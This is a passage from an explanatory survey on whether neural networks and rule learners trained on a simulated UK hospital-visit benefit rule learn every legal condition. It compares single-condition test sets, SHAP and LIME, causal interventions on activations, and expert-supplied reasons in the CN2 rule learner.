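The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because the simplified version also dropped the irrelevant features. In *Responsible AI*, a University of Groningen bachelor's thesis supervised by Steging, Rijsbosch removed those features but kept all six conditions. Networks trained on fail-many data then scored around 85% on the fail-one test, up from about 74%. So the irrelevant features were part of the difficulty, more than the 1993 experiment had suggested, but most networks trained without them still learned an incomplete rule.

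### Scores for all six conditions

As in 1993, the networks trained on 2,400 fail-many cases must have been getting more than two conditions wrong. They scored only 71% to 73% on the fail-one test, where networks that had learned four conditions perfectly and missed two would score 83.3%. Their ordinary accuracy, however, was almost exactly what such networks would achieve.

Rijsbosch checked this directly. He repeated the experiment with a test set for every condition and averaged 100 runs. His networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,400 cases, scored as follows:

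| Condition tested | Trained on fail-many | Trained on fail-one |
|---|---|---|
| Pensionable age | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| Contributions | 76.9% | 92.8% |
| Spouse | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Not absent from the UK | 85.2% | 96.1% |
| Capital | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Distance | 50.5% | 86.1% |

Networks trained on fail-many data scored 98.6% on the ordinary test but did not properly learn the spouse condition, even though it depends on a single yes-or-no feature. They scored 84.5% on the spouse test, in which half the claimants are not the patient's spouse. If they approved all the real spouses, they also approved about three in ten of the others.

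A likely explanation is that the networks were weighing a claimant's failed conditions together. In fail-many data, a refused claimant usually fails about four conditions. A network can get nearly all such cases right by refusing claimants who fail several conditions, while overlooking a single failure if the rest of the claim looks good. In that case, the proxy is the general state of the claim, and the network treats no condition as the strict requirement it is in the rule. Steging, Schomaker and Verheij (2019) had already reported in *The XAI Paradox* that systems trained on several combined conditions often learn a confounding structure in the data instead of the individual conditions.

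Rijsbosch also tried adding nodes to the hidden layers, which raised the fail-one score to about 80% at most. Networks with more layers did not converge. Training on more fail-many data raised the score to about 90%, compared with the 81% to 83% that Steging and colleagues got from 50,000 cases. Part of the difference may come from how he generated the contributions. Judging by his failure counts, about four in ten random claimants had paid enough, instead of one in five, which would roughly double the number of cases that fail on any other condition alone.

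### A benefit modelled on a real one

Rijsbosch then wrote a second rule, based on the Dutch childcare benefit. He chose it because of the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. A claimant needs Dutch nationality or a residence permit, must receive general child benefit and must use a registered childcare centre. The rule also has conditions on childcare hours and their price, on work or study by both partners, and on income, with a higher limit for families with more than one child. He simplified some of the conditions; in the real scheme, for instance, income affects the amount paid and there is no cut-off.

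He generated 28,000 training cases from the rule, with 15 relevant and 85 irrelevant features. After fail-many training, the network with one hidden layer scored 98.6% on the ordinary test. It scored 98% on each of the two conditions that depend on one yes-or-no fact, but 69% on hours and price and 63% on nationality, where guessing gives 50%. After fail-one training, it scored 91% on nationality and half a percentage point lower than before on the ordinary test.

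The pattern therefore does not depend on the peculiar conditions of the hospital-visit benefit. The thesis provides little evidence about the system the Dutch authority actually used, since Rijsbosch generated his claimants, gave each condition an equal share of the refusals and used the rule to assign every label. The 63% also mixes two kinds of error that a developer should count separately, because they would affect people very differently: approving foreign parents who have no permit, and refusing those who have one.

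### From an experiment to a procedure

Steging and colleagues turned their experiment into a general procedure. It needs only a model's answers, so it works for any kind of model. In a short restatement, Steging and colleagues illustrate it with the average scores of the three networks trained on 50,000 cases:

1. Measure accuracy on an ordinary test set, and continue if it is high enough. The networks trained on fail-many data scored 99.8%.
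2. Use knowledge of the rule to build a test set for each condition of interest, here the age condition.
3. Run the model on that test set and compare its answers with the right ones. The networks scored 63.2%.
4. If the result is poor, change the training data so that the condition matters on its own, and retrain. After training on fail-one data the networks scored 97.7% on age and 99.3% on the ordinary test.

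The first step works as a minimum standard but not as a way to rank models. With 2,400 cases, the networks with the sounder rationale had lower ordinary accuracy.

Steging and colleagues compare the procedure to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time on inputs whose correct output they know. Both use known answers, but a programmer can run the component that checks age by itself, and a network has no such component. The tester has to isolate the condition by making sure that every other condition holds. A programmer can also rewrite a faulty component and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining may change how a network handles all six conditions, so the tester must repeat every test afterwards.

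Under modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter software standard described in NASA guidance, testers must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Testing every combination of six yes-or-no conditions takes 64 cases. When all six must hold, seven cases are enough to meet the standard: one in which every condition holds, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. The six failing cases have the same form as the ineligible cases in fail-one data. Seven cases are enough for a program because a programmer can read the line that compares age with 60. A network has no such line to read and might refuse a claimant of 20 but approve one of 50, so the tester needs to try many ages.

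The CheckList framework brought similar tests from software engineering to software that handles language. According to *AutoTestForge* (2025), other researchers have since applied it to translation, hate-speech detection and clinical models.

Reading through a sample of the model's decisions would probably have failed here, because at 99.8% accuracy a random sample of 100 ordinary decisions has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes. *Position* (2026), which argues for structured behavioural tests of AI agents, calls such inspection good practice but unreliable and prone to confirmation bias.

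### What a good score leaves open

Step 2 is the hardest part, and Steging and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet specify how to construct the test sets. It relies on an expert who knows the rule, and Rijsbosch objects, much as Bench-Capon does, that people who turn to complex models normally lack such knowledge. Steging's answer, in his slides, is to "test what you do know". A developer who knows only that the benefit is meant for pensioners can test that one condition, but building fail-one data for a whole rule requires knowing all its conditions.

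Even someone who knows the rule may test too little of it. Steging and colleagues built test sets for age and distance because Bench-Capon had found those two conditions missing. The low fail-one scores showed that there were faults in the other four, but nobody knew which conditions were responsible until Rijsbosch tested each one. Combinations of conditions cause more trouble. *AutoTestForge* lists difficulty in capturing interactions as one of CheckList's weaknesses, and the Age-Gender set has a similar one. A network gets one average score on that set across claimants who differ in contributions, capital and distance, so it could misjudge age in some rare combination of these without losing much of its score.

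Retraining also changes what the Age-Gender set measures. Claimants who fail only on age are rare in the fail-many data, so the set tests how well a network trained on that data handles unfamiliar cases. They make up a sixth of all refusals in the fail-one data, which makes the set close to an ordinary test set for that condition after retraining. The high scores after retraining are good evidence that the network handles this kind of claimant, but weaker evidence about claimants unlike any in its training data.

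Finally, a score covers only the values in the test set. The Age-Gender set includes women of 55 and 60 but none in between, so a network that starts approving women at 56 could still score 100%. Even when the score is high, the mistakes may all fall in one group. A score of 98.5% means about 600 mistakes in 40,000 cases, and since the set has 1,000 women aged exactly 60, all the mistakes could be refusals of women who had just reached pensionable age. To check the thresholds, a developer would have to test every age from 55 to 65 and look at the results for each age and sex separately.

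## Whether explanation tools and internal analysis reveal a missing condition

Developers must know a condition to build a test set for it. A developer who knows only part of a rule might hope to examine the network instead and see which facts it uses. Researchers have tried this on the hospital-visit networks, first by running a network backwards and later with standard explanation tools. Others have studied the inner workings of networks trained on games, arithmetic and invented functions, where they also knew the right answers.

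### Running the network in reverse

In 1993 Bench-Capon turned the output node of a trained network into its input, fed it the value 1 (for "entitled"), and read the resulting values of the 64 features. He had scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. He treated a feature as irrelevant if its value was near 0.5, and as more relevant the further its value was from 0.5. The result roughly describes the typical approved claimant. Approved claimants are always the patient's spouse and never abroad, so those two features should come out near 1 and near 0 respectively.

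Averaging each feature over the eligible claimants cannot reveal the distance condition. Half of these claimants visit an in-patient and half an out-patient, so patient type averages about 0.5, as do the 52 irrelevant features. Distance also averages near the middle of its range, because the in-patients are in hospitals less than 50 miles away and the out-patients are in hospitals further off. The averages for these two features would therefore be the same whether a network had learned the distance condition perfectly or ignored it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij point out in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* that the same thing happens with any "exclusive or" condition. Bench-Capon recognised that his method missed combinations of features.

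### How SHAP and LIME score features

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. To explain the output for one claimant, SHAP starts from the network's average output over many cases. It then sets the features to the claimant's values one at a time and credits each change in the average output to the feature just set. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders, or over a sample if there are too many. A claimant's scores add up to the difference between the network's output for her and its average output.

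Suppose a model applies only the distance condition, and half the claims meet it, so its average output is 0.5. A claimant whose husband is an out-patient 74 miles away gets an output of 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide among the input features.

| Order | Credit to patient type | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient type first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distance first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

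Fixing one feature alone doesn't change the probability that the condition is met, since half of all out-patients and half of all patients with distant hospitals meet it. Fixing the second feature as well determines whether the condition is met. Both features get a clear score, so SHAP can detect a combination that the 1993 method misses.

A model that has the condition backwards would approve distant in-patients and nearby out-patients. It would give the same claimant an output of 0, and both features would score −0.25. SHAP's usual bar chart summarizes a model by averaging the absolute value of each feature's scores over many cases, so the two models would produce identical charts, although one of them is wrong about every claimant.

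LIME explains a network's output for a single claimant. It makes many altered copies of the claimant, records the network's output for each, fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, and presents the weights as the explanation. Steging and colleagues recall an example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. That error is easy to spot because snow is not part of a wolf. A similar error is harder to spot in the hospital-visit networks, because the proxy for a missing condition is the rule's other conditions. The highest-scoring features are therefore all relevant, and the only sign of a problem is a relevant feature that scores too low.

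### The 2021 test on the hospital-visit networks

Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to networks whose faults they had already measured with single-condition tests. They trained three network shapes on fail-many and fail-one data, using 2,400 and 50,000 cases of each, and averaged the SHAP scores over 500 claims from an ordinary test set. LIME has no method for aggregating explanations, so they examined ten for each of the 12 combinations of shape, data type and size. None of these contradicted the SHAP results.

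With 2,400 fail-many cases, SHAP revealed the fault. Patient type and sex were not among the 20 highest-scoring features, and distance scored about as low as the useless features. The low score for distance was accurate, since these networks scored 50% on the distance test and so made almost no use of distance.

With 50,000 fail-many cases, distance and patient type both scored high. Sex still scored low, but this didn't suggest a problem, because sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65. A developer who compared the chart with the rule would have found that every relevant feature scored as it should. Yet the networks scored only 64% on the distance test. If they approved everyone who met the distance condition, they also approved about 71% of those who didn't. Steging and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME alone would not have revealed the problem.

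Distance and patient type had high SHAP scores in three of the four kinds of network, and those three got 64%, 86% and 97% on the distance test. A high SHAP score therefore shows that a network uses a feature, but not that it uses it correctly. Under the rule, the patient type determines which side of 50 miles qualifies, and a claim on the wrong side must always be refused. If a network instead weighs a claimant's failed conditions together, distance will affect many of its outputs on ordinary data but will rarely decide a claim that meets every other condition.

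The tools did less well on age than on distance, even with the small dataset. For networks trained on 2,400 fail-many cases, Steging and colleagues list only sex, patient type and distance as relevant features with little weight, so age presumably had more weight. Yet those networks scored only 52% on the age test. Networks trained on 2,400 fail-one cases scored 86% on that test, but the paper describes their weight on age as low.

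One individual explanation contained a hint of a missing condition that did not appear in the summary. It was for the 84-year-old woman whose husband is an out-patient 74 miles away. A network trained on 50,000 fail-many cases correctly approved her, but SHAP and LIME gave little weight to patient type and distance. Under the rule, changing either one would have made her ineligible, so both should have had high scores. The low score for sex was correct, because she is past pensionable age for either sex. To interpret the scores, a reader has to work out what each feature should have contributed for that claimant, which takes the same knowledge of the rule as writing a test.

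SHAP and LIME describe a model's outputs, right or wrong, without reference to the legal rule, so a person has to compare the description with the law. They are most useful when the description includes something that plainly should not be there, like the snow, or leaves out a feature altogether. A developer could learn more from SHAP by plotting its scores for distance separately for in-patients and out-patients. But if she knows enough to draw that plot, she can also vary the distance and check the network's outputs, as Bench-Capon did.

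### Swapping a quantity inside the network

SHAP and LIME only compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes in between from its activations, the values its nodes produce on a given case. If a network checks a condition, its activations should show whether the condition holds. In a causal test, researchers change the activations that seem to show this and see whether the answer changes as the rule requires.

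Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran such a test on a rule with two conditions. They asked Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two bounds. One way to do this is to check whether the price is above the lower bound, check whether it is below the upper bound, and answer "yes" if both hold. To test whether Alpaca works like this, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

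1. Run the model on a price of $3.50 with bounds of $1.30 and $8.55. Both conditions hold, and the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on $9.50 with the same bounds, and save the activations that supposedly record the upper-bound check. This check fails.
3. Run the first case again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones. The answer should become "no".
4. Do the same with the activations for the lower-bound check. Both prices pass that check, so the answer should stay "yes".

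The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not know where Alpaca might store these records, so they trained a search procedure to find the combinations of activations that, when swapped, most often produced the predicted answer. The hypothesis with two checks scored about 85%, as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. Two rival hypotheses, including one in which the model computes the distance from the midpoint of the range, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for randomly chosen combinations.

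All these hypothetical methods give the right answer for every price, so no test set could have distinguished them. A causal test can, which is its main advantage over a single-condition test. The distinction may not matter much to a benefit office, since a model that reaches the right answer in every case by an unusual method still pays the right people. It matters more if the office expects cases unlike any it can test, because the model's answers will then depend on its method. Wu and colleagues found that the same internal records worked when they changed the inputs and the instructions.

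If an experimenter copies activations from a refused claim into an approved one and the answer changes to a refusal, she may have copied the answer rather than a condition. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, designed a control for this. They gave language models eight examples and the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They then took a run whose answer was "dog" and copied in activations from a run where the number was also greater than 5 but the rule's two answers were reversed, making the answer "cat". At certain middle layers, the answer almost always stayed "dog". When the activations came from a run whose number failed the condition, the answer changed nearly every time. Those layers therefore carried whether the condition held, not the answer word. The result met their criteria in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six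 languages.

A causal test for the age condition in a benefit network would need a similar control. The experimenter could take a woman of 70 whom the network refuses for having too much capital, and copy the supposed record of her age check into an approved claim. The approval should stand, and if it turned into a refusal, the record would contain something other than age.

### A network trained on a secret function

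Alpaca and the models in *Test, then Route* received their rules as text. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a challenge closer to the problem of the hospital-visit networks. He wrote a short program that labels each pair of whole numbers as 0 or 1, then trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network was about 97% accurate on the other half. Casper kept the program secret, and contestants had to recover it by analysing the network.

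Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, worked out most of what the network did but did not find the program. The network assigned a score to each of the two numbers, combined the scores into two totals, and answered 1 if both totals passed a threshold. They could find no formula for the scores, which amounted to a compressed copy of the training data. They concluded that the network had memorised the training pairs and filled in the other pairs from their neighbours, and that nobody could recover the program from the network because the network had not learned it.

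To check this account, they took every part of the network's internal state that should have been irrelevant and replaced it with values from other inputs. If the answers depend only on whether each of the two totals passes its threshold, these replacements should not change them. About 94% of the answers stayed the same when all the replacements were made together. Most of the changes came from simplifications they had made knowingly, such as treating each total as only above or below its threshold.

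The mechanism has the same form as a legal rule with two conditions, because both totals must pass. An analyst who found it in a benefit network might mistake the totals for two conditions of the benefit. Here the totals were convenient summaries of the data, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not link them to any step in Casper's program. A causal test would confirm that the network uses the totals, but not that they are part of the rule.

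Casper accepted the solution, though his *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes the challenge as solved "with some reservations". He agreed that the network seemed to interpolate, but saw the failure to recover the program as a limitation for anyone who hopes to learn about a subject by studying a network trained on it. He also wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered along the curved boundaries between the two labels, which the solution did not explain. Another analyst later examined the same network and argued that it contained a coherent procedure, in which each row of the table of pairs had its own pattern and approximate cut-off points. So even for a one-layer network, two careful analyses disagreed about whether it had learned something like a rule.

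The challenge provides some evidence that internal analysis can reveal a missing rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found a mechanism that accounted for nearly all the network's answers and contained no formula. This kind of argument requires a nearly complete account, because whatever the account leaves out could include the condition. Theirs left about 6% of the answers unexplained, and the network was wrong on only 1.4% of all pairs. A hospital-visit network can miss two of the six conditions and still be about 99% accurate on ordinary fail-many claims, so an account that left 6% of its answers unexplained could not settle whether it had learned either condition. Comparing the challenge network's answers with the correct ones showed where it went wrong, and anyone with the program could do that in seconds. The solvers spent about 24 working hours on each of Casper's two challenges, and several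 more days on checks and writing up.

### Neurons that follow the rules of Othello

In the board game Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Researchers trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on sequences of random legal moves, without giving it the rules, and more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looks for pieces of the legal-move rule in the model's individual neurons (nodes).

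For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the board state. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular square is empty, so its branches can be rewritten as a logical rule. One neuron might respond when a certain square is blank, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own. In the network's sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

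An accurate description of when a neuron is active does not prove that the network relies on that neuron. To test for reliance, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal, and disabled the neurons that matched the first. They compared positions in which only the first pattern made the move legal with positions in which only the second did. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the probability that the network gave to the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The neurons matter for the pattern they match, but in more than nine in ten positions in the first group, the move kept at least a hundredth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms they did not find.

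Their software can also list the neurons that respond to a pattern the user enters. If the user enters a condition and the list is empty, the network may still have learned it, because more than half the neurons in that layer do not fit a short rule and the condition may be spread across them. The trees also check at most four facts in a row, so they may miss any rule that joins five or more, and eligibility for the hospital-visit benefit depends on 12. Because OthelloGPT plays almost perfectly, the study could not test whether the method detects when part of a rule is missing.

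### Rules for when a neuron matters

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents a method called MechaRule. A language model first compares problems that the model under study got right with problems it got wrong, and proposes simple descriptions that might separate them. For arithmetic, these include "first operand divisible by 3" and "result between 175 and 200". An algorithm combines the descriptions into rules that predict success. The method then disables groups of neurons by replacing their activations with average values. If disabling a group changes enough answers, the method splits that group and repeats the test on the smaller groups until it reaches single neurons. For each influential neuron, it learns a rule that predicts which answers will change when that neuron is disabled.

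The language model Qwen2-7B solved 72% of the arithmetic problems, and MechaRule found 135 influential neurons in it. For every problem the model had solved, at least one of these neurons was enough, when disabled alone, to make the answer wrong. For 114 of the neurons, the learned rule predicted the changes well on problems held back for testing. As a control, Sovrano and colleagues made the first set of rules meaningless by shuffling the records of success and failure before extracting them. Over all the main experiments, this cut the number of neurons with a reliable rule from 399 to 124.

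They also compared the quick search with disabling every candidate neuron in turn, which is slower. Among neurons that could turn Qwen2-7B's correct answers into wrong ones, the quick search found 120 of 160, including all 48 of the strongest, with about 2% of the effort. Among neurons that could turn wrong answers into correct ones, it found only 11 of 168. Failing to find a neuron this way is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially when a developer is looking for neurons that could correct the model's errors.

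The rules also describe when a neuron is needed, whereas the conditions of a statute define the legal rule itself. For example, "result between 175 and 200" is not part of the definition of addition. Sovrano and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models do arithmetic with many such partial tricks rather than one exact procedure. In a benefit network, a neuron that mattered only for claimants between 45 and 60 would be a useful clue that the age threshold was wrong. But the method can only use descriptions that a person or language model has proposed. It also needs examples of failures, and a hospital-visit network with 99.8% accuracy on ordinary claims makes about four mistakes in 2,000. A developer would have to add single-condition test cases to get more failures, and those cases would expose the fault without the method.

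### Finding a condition and failing to find one

If a hospital-visit network ignores age, an experimenter who looks inside it for the age condition will find that every swap fails, because there is no record of an age check. The swaps would also fail if the network did check age but kept the record in a form that her search could not find. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search "could easily be a failure of the alignment search algorithm". A single-condition test avoids this problem. If the network approves a 10-year-old claimant who meets the other five conditions, it has not learned the age condition, however it works inside.

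A more powerful search creates the opposite problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the search may use arbitrarily complicated combinations of activations, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. They also demonstrate this on language models with random, untrained weights. These models could not work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, yet the swaps came out as predicted 100% of the time. In effect, the search procedure itself had solved the task. An experimenter with the same freedom might find an age check in a network that has none.

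Most researchers restrict the search to linear combinations, so the proof does not apply. Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information that doesn't always hold. Even a restricted search can mislead. Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for a separate component that turns the truth of the condition into the answer word, and found a linear combination that passed every swap between "dog" and "cat". It had almost no effect when they applied it to the answers "fox" and "owl", so it was not the general mechanism that the first test suggested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, adds that a successful intervention may work through a route that the unmodified model does not use.

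A few wrong answers on a single-condition test are enough to prove a fault, but a perfect score is evidence only about the values tested. A well-controlled causal test can support the claim that a model checks a condition in general, which makes it more plausible that the model will handle untested values correctly. However, it is poor at proving that a condition is missing. Most of these studies also began with models that already did the task well. Thavarasa and Sukumar required at least 85% accuracy and discarded any item for which the model got one of the prompts wrong.

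It would therefore make sense to run the single-condition tests first and use internal analysis on the models that pass. Internal analysis could also suggest new tests, for instance if a neuron responds to an age that appears nowhere in the rule. But someone would still need to know the rule, because even a complete and correct description of a network would list only what the network does, and they would have to notice that an age limit was missing.

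### Legal concepts inside language models

Nobody appears to have published a causal test of whether a network trained on a legal rule checks each of the rule's conditions. The closest work, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026), studies 26 factors that lawyers use in American trade-secret disputes, such as whether the plaintiff took no security measures or whether competitors could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. Each factor favours one side without deciding the case, so factors are not like the conditions in a benefit rule.

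Zhang and Ashley had language models write several thousand short passages, each expressing one factor, and fed the passages to three small language models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect each factor. The probes separated passages with a factor from passages without it almost perfectly, for all 26 factors in all three models. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the activations may reflect the typical wording of a factor as much as its legal meaning.

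Zhang and Ashley also looked for single internal features that could detect a factor. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the secret could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". A court would treat these as different facts. The shared feature makes the distinction worth testing with passages that differ only on that point, but it does not prove that the model confuses the two facts, because other activations may distinguish them.

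Detecting a factor in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. For example, every hospital-visit network receives the claimant's age as an input, so a probe might well recover her age from the hidden nodes of a network whose answers hardly depend on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating detection as evidence of use. Suppressing or amplifying a feature and watching the output would settle whether the model uses Zhang and Ashley's factors, but they leave those experiments to future work.

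Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did intervene on neurons, but they tested legal tasks as a whole. They disabled the 0.5% of neurons that mattered most for a benchmark of American case law, and the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 68% to almost zero. Disabling the same number of random neurons left it at 65%. In the same model, though, disabling the neurons chosen for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation, so many of those neurons were probably not specific to law. An experiment on whole tasks cannot show which condition of which rule a neuron helps the model apply.

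The hospital-visit networks would be good for testing a finer method of internal analysis, because they are tiny by current standards and their data are public. A researcher could train some networks that ignore distance and others that apply it correctly, then ask an analyst to tell them apart using only the activations.

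## Adding an expert's reasons to the training cases

Single-condition tests and internal analysis both examine a model after training. Možina, Žabkar, Bench-Capon and Bratko changed the training data instead. A label records that an office refused a claim but not why, so a program can learn any rule that fits the labels. Možina and colleagues added the actual reason to a few claims and made the program use it, a method they call argument-based machine learning. Instead of a neural network, they used a program that produces written rules, so that a person could read what it had learned.

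### The rule learner and Mrs Brown's hair

The program was CN2, which Clark and Niblett published in 1989. It learns rules such as "IF capital > 3,000 THEN not eligible". To build a rule, it adds conditions one at a time and keeps the few best candidates at each step, rating them by how often they would probably be right on new cases. A rule "covers" the cases that satisfy its IF part. Once CN2 has a rule, it sets aside the covered cases that have the label the rule predicts, then looks for another rule to cover the remaining cases with that label.

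Možina and colleagues explain their change to CN2 with three applications for credit:

| Customer | Pays regularly | Rich | Hair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Brown | no | yes | blond | approved |
| Mr Grey | no | no | grey | refused |
| Miss White | yes | no | blond | approved |

"IF hair is blond THEN approve" is right about all three customers. It also covers two approvals, while "rich" covers only Mrs Brown's and "pays regularly" only Miss White's. CN2's rating favours rules that cover more cases. It adds *m* imaginary cases to those a rule covers, with approvals in the same proportion as in the whole data:

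rating = (approvals covered + *m* × overall share of approvals) / (cases covered + *m*)

With *m* = 2, the paper's default, blond hair gets a rating of (2 + 4/3)/4 = 0.83 and wealth gets (1 + 4/3)/3 = 0.78, so the program would choose the proxy.

Suppose the manager adds that Mrs Brown received credit because she is rich. In the modified program, ABCN2, a rule covers a case with a reason attached only if the rule also contains that reason. The rule "blond" therefore no longer covers Mrs Brown, but the rule "rich" does. The program starts its search from the reason, so it is guaranteed to find a rule that contains it.

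Even when the manager gives a reason, the program can keep hair colour as an unnecessary condition, because "IF blond AND rich" also covers Mrs Brown. The reason given for Mrs Brown also doesn't affect Miss White, whom the program may still approve for being blond until the manager explains that she pays regularly.

### Six explanations for 1,680 claims

The co-authors who ran the learning experiments did not know the rule of the hospital-visit benefit. They had 2,400 fail-many claims, of which they used 1,680 for learning and 720 as an ordinary test set. Without any reasons, the program found six grounds for refusal:

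- capital above 2,900
- age 59 or under
- absence from the UK
- not being the patient's spouse
- no contributions in either year 2 or year 4
- age over 89

These rules were 99% accurate on both sets. The last rule is wrong because the benefit has no upper age limit. Both distance rules and nine of the ten rules needed for contributions were missing.

To decide which claims to explain, the researchers split the learning set ten times, each time training the program on 70% of it and testing on the rest. An expert then gave the reason for the claim that the program had misclassified most often, and the researchers retrained the program on all the claims before repeating the cycle.

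The expert's first explanation was that a claimant had not paid in years 1, 4 and 5. The second concerned an in-patient whose hospital was too far away. It produced a distance rule for in-patients and removed the rule about people over 89, which had presumably covered some of the same refusals. Three more explanations concerned contributions, and one concerned an out-patient whose hospital was too near. The internal tests then found no more mistakes, and the procedure stopped. The paper reports seven explained claims but describes six, the number Steging and colleagues also report. Accuracy on the test set was now 99.8%, or one mistake in 720.

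The reasons probably helped with distance because CN2 adds conditions one at a time. The distance condition is an "exclusive or" of two features, so neither feature on its own looks better than the 52 irrelevant ones. A reason that mentions both lets the search start with the pair. The learned threshold was 735, only 2% below the true value of 750 in this version of the data, but in-patients and out-patients whose distances fall between the two values end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

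### What the final rules still miss

Contributions were the hardest condition. "At least four of five years" is a simple count, but a list of IF-THEN rules needs a separate rule for each of the ten pairs of unpaid years. The final list had rules for two of those pairs, plus three rules that each require three particular unpaid years.

Because the rules are readable, anyone can work out which claimants they accept. Twenty-six patterns of paid and unpaid years should disqualify a claimant. The rules learned without reasons reject 8 of them, and the final rules reject 16. Of the ten patterns with exactly two unpaid years, the final rules reject only two. The one mistake on the test set was on a claimant with two unpaid years, an 84-year-old man who had missed years 1 and 3.

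The expert contributed to this because his first explanation listed three unpaid years when two would have been enough. A rule has to contain the whole of the expert's reason, so the program produced a rule that was too narrow, and that rule is still in the final list.

The program never learned that the age limit differs for men and women. Every man between 60 and 65 in the learning data who should have been refused on age also failed another condition, so ignoring sex caused no mistakes for anyone to explain. This was the likely outcome. If claimants meet each condition half the time, 2,400 fail-many claims include about eight men of that age generated to fail the age condition, and the chance that at least one of them meets the other five conditions is 22%. Choosing which claims to explain by the program's errors therefore misses the same faults that an ordinary test set misses.

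Even so, the reasons improved the rules more than the rise from 99% to 99.8% suggests. If we assume each year is equally likely to be paid or unpaid, and ignore small threshold errors, the first rules would score about 86% on fail-one data and the final rules between 96% and 97%.

### Training on wrong decisions

Real benefit files contain mistakes, so Možina and colleagues also replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. About half of the replacements match the original label by chance, which means that the share of wrong labels is half the share replaced. The test labels stayed correct. The averages over ten runs were:

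| Labels replaced | Labels actually wrong | CN2 | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 1% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

Adding reasons helped at every rate of label error, most of all when one label in ten was wrong. The paper cites Dutch experiments in which officials got 20% or more of cases wrong. That error rate corresponds to the bottom row, where the benefit is less than two points.

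The experiment also favored the method because the researchers reused the explanations they had collected on clean data, all of which were correct. When the files contain wrong labels, many of the claims that the program misclassifies will be ones that the office decided wrongly, and an expert can't give a valid reason for those decisions. She might correct the label instead, which would be useful, but the experiment did not test that. It also did not test consistent errors, such as an office misreading the same condition in every claim.

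### Other programs with readable rules

Researchers had already tried two other kinds of readable rule on the hospital-visit data. Set beside CN2, they found these grounds for refusal:

| Ground for refusal | Association rules | HeRO | CN2 | CN2 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | found | found | found | found |
| Man aged 60 to 64 | partly | missed | missed | missed |
| Too few contributions | missed | missed | 8 of 26 patterns | 16 of 26 patterns |
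| Not the spouse | missed | found | found | found |
| Absent from the UK | missed | found | found | found |
| Too much capital | missed | found | found | found |
| Hospital at the wrong distance | in-patients only | one type of patient | missed | found |

Association rules come from the analysis of supermarket baskets and take the form "shoppers who buy A and B usually buy C". In *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain*, Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng (2000) gave their program 1,200 claims, with irrelevant features removed and numerical values already divided at roughly the right thresholds. It still missed most of the grounds for refusal. They blame the algorithm because it links only attributes that are present, while a claimant fails the spouse condition by lacking an attribute.

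Readable rules helped the researchers find the true age threshold for men. They had deliberately put men of exactly 65, who qualify, in the same age band as men who are too young. The program produced rules for refusing men in that band, but these held in only 10 of 13 cases. The researchers looked up the three exceptions and found that all were 65.

*Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) describes HeRO, a program that learns defeasible rules, which stronger rules can override. HeRO starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the rule that raises accuracy most. On the hospital-visit data, it learned to grant the benefit by default and to refuse it on five grounds. These rules were 99.8% accurate, although none of them involved contributions. On fail-one data, HeRO scored 82%.

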